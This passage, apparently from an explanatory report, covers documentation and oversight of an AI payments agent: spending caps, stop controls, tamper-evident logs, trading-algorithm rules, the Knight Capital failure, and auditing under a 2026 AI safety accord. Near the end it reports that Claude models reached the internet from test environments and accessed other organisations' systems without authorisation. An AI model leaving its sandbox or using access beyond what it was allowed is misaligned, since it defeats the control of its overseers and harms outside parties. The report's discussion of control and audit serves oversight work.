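A reliability document and a compliance document would share much of their content, because readers of both need the agent's limits, the names of the people responsible and the latest test results. EthicAI, a British company that sells independent assessments of AI systems, told the FSB that firms should name an accountable person for each class of action an agent can take. Anyone could then find out within minutes who is accountable for an action that has gone wrong, whether they are the clerk on duty that morning or an investigator a year later.

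Somebody also has to keep two documents consistent. Suppose the company lowers its approval threshold from €10,000 to €8,000 after a fraud. The head of accounts payable updates the manual the same afternoon, but nobody tells the lawyer who maintains the regulators' file. An inspector who relies on the file will check the wrong payments. Staff are likely to notice mistakes in a document they use every day, but mistakes in a file that people open once a year can remain for most of the year.

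### How documents drift from practice

If staff expect a regulator to read a document, they may write what they think the regulator wants to find. In its document, the payments company promises a telephone call before every change of bank details. On busy Fridays, the clerks might start approving changes from long-standing suppliers without calling. Nobody would want to write this down, because the entry would be evidence of a breach, so the document would no longer describe what the clerks do. The clerks may stop recording near misses for the same reason, although the company could learn a lot from those entries.

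Regulators can make this worse by accepting attestations, which are signed statements that a control exists. EthicAI, which earns money by assessing the gap between what organisations attest to and what their evidence supports, reports that such a gap exists. The distinction is still useful, because an attestation gives a manager's conclusion without letting the reader see what somebody examined, as evidence does. Certification to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard, covers how an organisation manages AI but, as EthicAI points out, doesn't test whether oversight of a particular system works. A certificate that covers supplier invoices also goes out of date if a manager lets the payments agent issue customer refunds.

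A compliance document can also delay needed rule changes. If a lawyer has to approve every edit, the company might wait six weeks to lower a threshold that a fraudster is already exploiting.

### The finance industry's objection to prescription

Large financial firms make a version of this argument to regulators. The Global Financial Markets Association (GFMA, 2026) told the FSB that rigid, technology-specific expectations "would quickly become obsolete". It wants firms to be free to update their controls after tests, incidents, near misses and changes by vendors, and to reuse their existing risk frameworks instead of building a parallel structure for AI. It also wants regulators to ask whether human review works in practice rather than whether a review step formally exists. JPMorgan Chase likewise asked for illustrative practices rather than fixed technical requirements.

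Both have an interest in light rules for banks. JPMorgan Chase is more open to rules for other companies, and suggests that authorities should expect minimum controls and disclosures from agent suppliers. GFMA gives a reason for this, noting that banks often lack the information and bargaining power to get these from suppliers themselves. But the payments company could make the same argument for rules on banks.

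The objection is strong against rules that prescribe a technique. If a regulator had required a particular approval screen two years ago, it might have locked in the plain prompt. Reviewers using that prompt in one experiment approved 55% of harmful requests. The objection is much weaker against a rule that imposes a duty and lets the firm choose the figure, such as "set a maximum value for each order".

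### Rules for trading algorithms

Trading firms have worked under rules of this second kind for years. Their algorithms spend money without anyone's approval, far faster than the payments agent. In the EU, these firms follow the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), usually called Regulatory Technical Standard 6 (RTS 6). In the US, brokers with access to an exchange follow the Market Access Rule, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2010. The legal-news site Mondaq summarises it as a duty to establish, document and maintain controls on the risks of that access.

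| Duty | EU: RTS 6 | US: Market Access Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Limits before an order goes out | Price limits, and maximum order values, order volumes and numbers of messages | Controls against erroneous or duplicate orders, and against orders above preset credit and capital thresholds |
| Stopping | The firm must be able to cancel any or all unexecuted orders immediately | No separate stop-button rule, but controls must manage the risks of market access |
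| Yearly review | A self-assessment and validation report, which internal audit checks and senior management approves | A review of how well the controls work, and a certification by the chief executive |

Several details of RTS 6 would suit the payments company. A firm must count every order towards its limits as soon as it sends it. After a set number of repeated executions, the trading system must switch itself off until a designated employee turns it back on. The trader in charge and an independent risk function must both monitor the trading, and alerts must arrive within five seconds of an event. The firm must test its systems at twice the highest volume of the past six months. If the payments company's busiest day in that period had 600 invoices, it would test its caps and alerts with 1,200.

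The stop control depends on records of which algorithm and which trader are behind each order. Without them, a firm can't cancel one algorithm's orders and leave the rest. ESMA, the EU's financial markets regulator, adds that a single decision should be enough to withdraw all orders or any subset of them. The control can cancel only unexecuted orders. It can't reverse a completed trade, just as a firm can't recall a payment after its recall window.

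### What failed at Knight Capital

The American rule was already in force on 1 August 2012, when the broker Knight Capital sent millions of erroneous orders to the stock market. According to CLMR's *SEC charges Knight Capital with violations of market access rule*, certain customer orders triggered a known coding defect in the firm's order router, which then could not detect when it had filled an order. Knight had also ignored error messages before it sent the orders, according to MLex's *SEC fines Knight Capital $12 mln for 2012 trading violations* (2013).

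Knight had preset capital thresholds and a tool that monitored risk. But Quimbee's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* explains that nobody had linked the tool to order entry, so exceeding a threshold did not stop any orders. The firm kept sending orders while its technology staff looked for the cause, and it lost $460 million. In the terms used for the payments agent, Knight had a cap and an alert but no enforcement point. Its staff also tried to diagnose the fault before stopping the system, whereas the payments company's clerk should stop the agent first.

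Knight agreed to pay $12 million in the first case under the Market Access Rule. The SEC (2013) found that the firm had lacked adequate safeguards and had not properly reviewed whether its controls worked. NYU SEED's *Knight Capital Americas LLC*, an entry in a database of enforcement cases, lists alleged breaches of the rule's paragraphs on annual review and certification as well as limits. Knight also had to hire an independent consultant. In *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, the law firm WilmerHale concluded that brokers need controls that halt a system when it behaves abnormally, and should check that their certifications comply with the rule.

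Knight's trading loss was 38 times the penalty, so avoiding such a loss was a far stronger reason than the fine to get its controls right. Despite that incentive, a legal duty and a yearly certification, Knight did not connect its monitoring tool to the orders.

### What a later review found

The UK kept RTS 6 after leaving the EU. The *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (August 2025), published by the UK regulator, the FCA, covered ten firms that trade with their own money. All ten had adequate controls on orders before they went out, and many ran those controls on an internal server so that an order in breach could not leave the firm, a safeguard Knight lacked.

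The weaknesses were mostly in the records and the organisation:

- Some firms had out-of-date policies, or tested their algorithms without a written procedure.
- Some had not recorded who owned a control, or had not defined which changes were important enough to need a review.
- Some self-assessments left out whole parts of RTS 6, such as IT outsourcing and the training of compliance staff.
- Some compliance staff understood the controls poorly, so they were in a weak position to challenge the traders.

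Self-assessments had nonetheless improved since a review in 2018. At some firms, outside auditors had reviewed them and often listed repairs that the firm then had to complete. The best inventories gave each algorithm's intended behaviour, owner, approved operators and risk limits. Some firms also went back to check whether staff had wrongly classed an important change as minor.

A firm can have sound controls and poor paperwork, so a limit can evidently work without good documents. But undocumented controls depend on people who remember them, and a control without a named owner may fail after the next reorganisation. The FCA doesn't report how many accidents or losses each firm had, so its review can't show whether better-documented firms were safer. The FCA started with the firms' own documents and followed up with data and meetings, but it doesn't describe trying to breach a limit itself.

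Knight is weak evidence too, because it is a single failure that people study for its size. To show that documentation prevents accidents, researchers would need comparable firms with and without a duty to document, but the rules applied to every firm in a market at the same time. The episode does show that a written threshold gives no protection unless software enforces it. RTS 6 also counters part of GFMA's objection. The Commission wrote it in 2016, and the FCA could still apply it nine years later because it leaves most figures to the firm.

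Trading algorithms are also easier to document than many agents. An order has a price, a quantity and a destination, and a limit can refer to each. The payments agent is similar, since the payment service receives an amount and an account number. An agent that negotiates with customers by email has few such values, so its document would have to rely more on examples and judgement.

### Evidence for each action

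A yearly review also provides little evidence of what an agent did on a given day. In *Article 14 at runtime*, a post on a European Commission forum, Sirkkavaara (2026) argues that the AI Act's oversight duty requires evidence for each consequential action, not only for each model. The post gives the example of an agent that reads, exports and then deletes data, a cumulative violation that only a record of the actions would reveal.

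Sirkkavaara wants the system to decide on each such action (permit, refer to a person or deny) and to record the reason. The log should also reveal tampering, which a hash chain makes possible. For record number n, the software calculates

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, rₙ)

where rₙ is the record, hₙ₋₁ is the code of the previous record, and H is a function that gives a different code if anything in its input changes. If somebody later edits Monday's record of a payment, its code no longer matches, and neither does any code after it. But a person who controls the whole log could recalculate every code, so the company should send the latest one to its outside auditor each evening. A hash chain also can't reveal an action that the software never recorded.

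In a reply to the post, Wehrung objects that accountability starts earlier, with the company justifying why it gave one agent permission to read, export and delete. Wehrung also fears a "Turing police" that treats every action as suspect. Sirkkavaara answers that nobody outside the company can check the justification without records of what the agent did. Sirkkavaara adds that banks already score every transaction but refer only a few to people. The two positions are compatible, and Wehrung ends by calling them interdependent layers. The oversight document should hold the reasons for each permission, and the log should show how the agent used it.

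Sirkkavaara overstates what the law requires. Article 14 doesn't mention a decision for every action, and he promotes his own open-source tool for producing records of these decisions. His advice is still sound in practice, and following it takes little storage. The payments agent makes 2,000 tool calls a day, or 500,000 in a year of 250 working days. At two kilobytes per record, a year's log fits into one gigabyte.

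Each record should include both the action and the authority behind it. JPMorgan Chase suggests keeping enough information to reconstruct who authorised a material action, under what scope, and how that authority passed from one agent to another. If a sub-agent pays the wrong account, the company can then trace the permission back to the person who granted it.

### The assembled document

One document can serve both groups of readers if the company keeps a single record and gives each group its own view. The duty clerk sees a page with the stop procedure and the names of deputies. The inspector sees the same entries with the evidence and legal reasoning attached. The clerks should not see the dates of stop drills or the list of seeded requests, and the agent should not be able to edit any part of the record.

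For the payments agent, the main entries might be:

| Requirement | Operational use | Evidence kept | Person responsible | Kind of legal duty it could help meet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent pays existing suppliers and never evaluates people | Staff know which tasks not to give it | Dated reviews of its purpose | Head of accounts payable | Classification under the AI Act |
| Unapproved payments can't exceed €50,000 in any 60 minutes or €200,000 a day | The payment service holds the excess and alerts the duty clerk | Settings in force, held payments, breach tests | Head of accounts payable | Risk management; preset limits |
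| Payments above €10,000 wait for a reviewer | The reviewer compares invoice, order and delivery record | Documents shown, decision, name, time | Head of accounts payable | Human oversight |
| Bank-detail changes wait for a call to the number on file 90 days ago | The reviewer learns something the agent can't | Telephone record, decision, seeded tests | Head of accounts payable | Human oversight |
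| The duty clerk can stop the agent alone, within 30 minutes of the first fault | The clerk stops first and investigates afterwards | Drill times, including the worst | Finance director | Ability to intervene and stop |
| The agent can't raise its caps, edit the log, create a supplier, restart itself or run code near bank credentials | A faulty agent can't remove its own limits | List of logins, breach tests | IT duty manager | Security and access control |
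| The log holds every tool call and the authority behind it | Staff can trace a wrong payment | Hash-chained log, with a daily code held outside | IT duty manager | Record-keeping |
| Emails identify the sender as an AI agent | Suppliers know when to phone a person | Sent messages | Head of accounts payable | Transparency |
| A clerk reviews any freeze on a supplier's payments after one day | A mistaken freeze ends quickly | Reason, reviewer, outcome | Head of accounts payable | Data protection, for self-employed suppliers |
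| A new model or tool goes live only after its tests | Staff know what has changed | Change record, test reports | Finance director | Change control; oversight of suppliers |

For this agent, the last column is mostly a precaution. It would save some work if a new purpose made the agent high-risk, but ten rows could not replace a technical file. The company should keep its legal analysis in an annex, so that a lawyer can revise it without delaying a change to a threshold.

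### Keeping the document and the software in step

RTS 6 requires firms to record each change to their trading software, including when it was made, who made it and who approved it. The payments company can do the same for every version of its document, and add the reason for the change and the tests it repeated. Each entry in the log should carry the version number. If the company lowered its threshold to €8,000 on 3 March, an auditor who finds a €9,000 payment made without approval on 2 March can see that it was within the rules at the time.

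An exception needs its own entry. RTS 6 lets a firm release a blocked order only for a specific trade, temporarily and in exceptional circumstances, after the risk function has verified it and a designated person has authorised it. When insurance premiums fall due, the payments company's entry might read:

> From Monday 09:00 to Friday 17:00, the hourly cap rises to €80,000 for annual insurance premiums only. The head of accounts payable requested the change, internal audit checked it, and the finance director authorised it. The payment service restores the €50,000 cap automatically.

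The head of accounts payable should count exceptions as well as record them. If the company grants the same exception four times in a year, the ordinary rule is probably wrong.

Each entry for an incident or near miss should identify the row that failed. If a clerk nearly approved a forged letter, the entry would give the time, the version in force, what stopped the payment and what the company changed. The entry stays open until the relevant test passes. Managers can encourage honest entries by treating the reporting of near misses as useful work, and by asking questions when a busy department reports none for a year.

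Supplier changes are harder to record because the company may not hear of them. RTS 6 makes a trading firm fully responsible for software it buys, and GFMA wants AI providers to disclose material changes to their models in good time. The payments company should require such notice in its contract, log the model's version with every call, and pause the agent if the version changes unexpectedly. A provider could still alter a model without changing its version label. To detect that, the company could run the same 50 old invoices through a test copy of the agent every morning and check whether the results differ.

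Drift between the document and the software is easiest to prevent when nobody has to copy a number. The company can keep its caps, thresholds and time limits in one structured file and generate both the readable document and the payment service's settings from it:

1. The head of accounts payable proposes a new value, and a second person approves it.
2. Software creates the next version of the document and sends the same value to the payment service.
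3. The payment service reports the settings it has actually loaded, once an hour.
4. Separate software compares them with the approved file, and alerts the duty clerk and pauses the agent if they differ.

This would catch an engineer who raises the cap to €80,000 directly in the payment service and forgets to restore it, but not a typing error in the file itself. If somebody enters €500,000 instead of €50,000 and the second person misses it, the document and the software will both contain the wrong cap. The breach tests should therefore use a figure from the finance director's signed decision. Software also can't generate a telephone call from the file, though it can refuse to record an approval until the telephone system shows a call.

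### Outside auditors

The largest AI companies are about to give outsiders a similar task. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a voluntary agreement of 29 September 2026 with four layers of control over frontier models: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an independent auditor or evaluator who assesses whether the controls work, and a board committee that oversees the other three layers. The agreement creates no legal requirements, but President Trump called it morally binding.

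On 3 December, the White House announced that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to form the internal team and hire the external auditor by 31 December 2026, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The companies also committed to minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 and "will aim" to hold a board committee meeting on compliance by the same day. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

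The auditors may arrive a month before the standards they are supposed to apply. The auditors could help write the standards, but they would then be judging their own work. In September, the auditor was to assess whether the controls worked, but the December statement refers to an auditor who will "monitor model safety". An auditor who does the daily monitoring becomes part of the system that someone else should audit.

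The accord asks companies to ensure that their models don't access technical systems in unintended ways. Mascellino notes that Anthropic has reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and accessed other organisations' systems without authorisation. To check for this, an auditor would need a complete list of test environments, their network records and permission to try to get out of one, because a policy forbidding such access would be little evidence of what models actually do. Failed tests matter as much as successful ones, and the auditor should be able to report them to the board committee without going through the team that runs the controls.

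At the payments company, an auditor would need the current and past versions of the document, the settings in force, the exceptions and incidents, and the raw log. The auditor should choose the samples and check them in both directions. Tracing payments from the log to the matching approvals and bank entries tests whether the records are true. Tracing payments from the bank statement to the log tests whether the log is complete, which a sample from the log alone can't do because it can't include payments that bypassed the log. If 5% of payments had bypassed it, a random sample of 59 from the bank statement would have about a 95% chance of including at least one.
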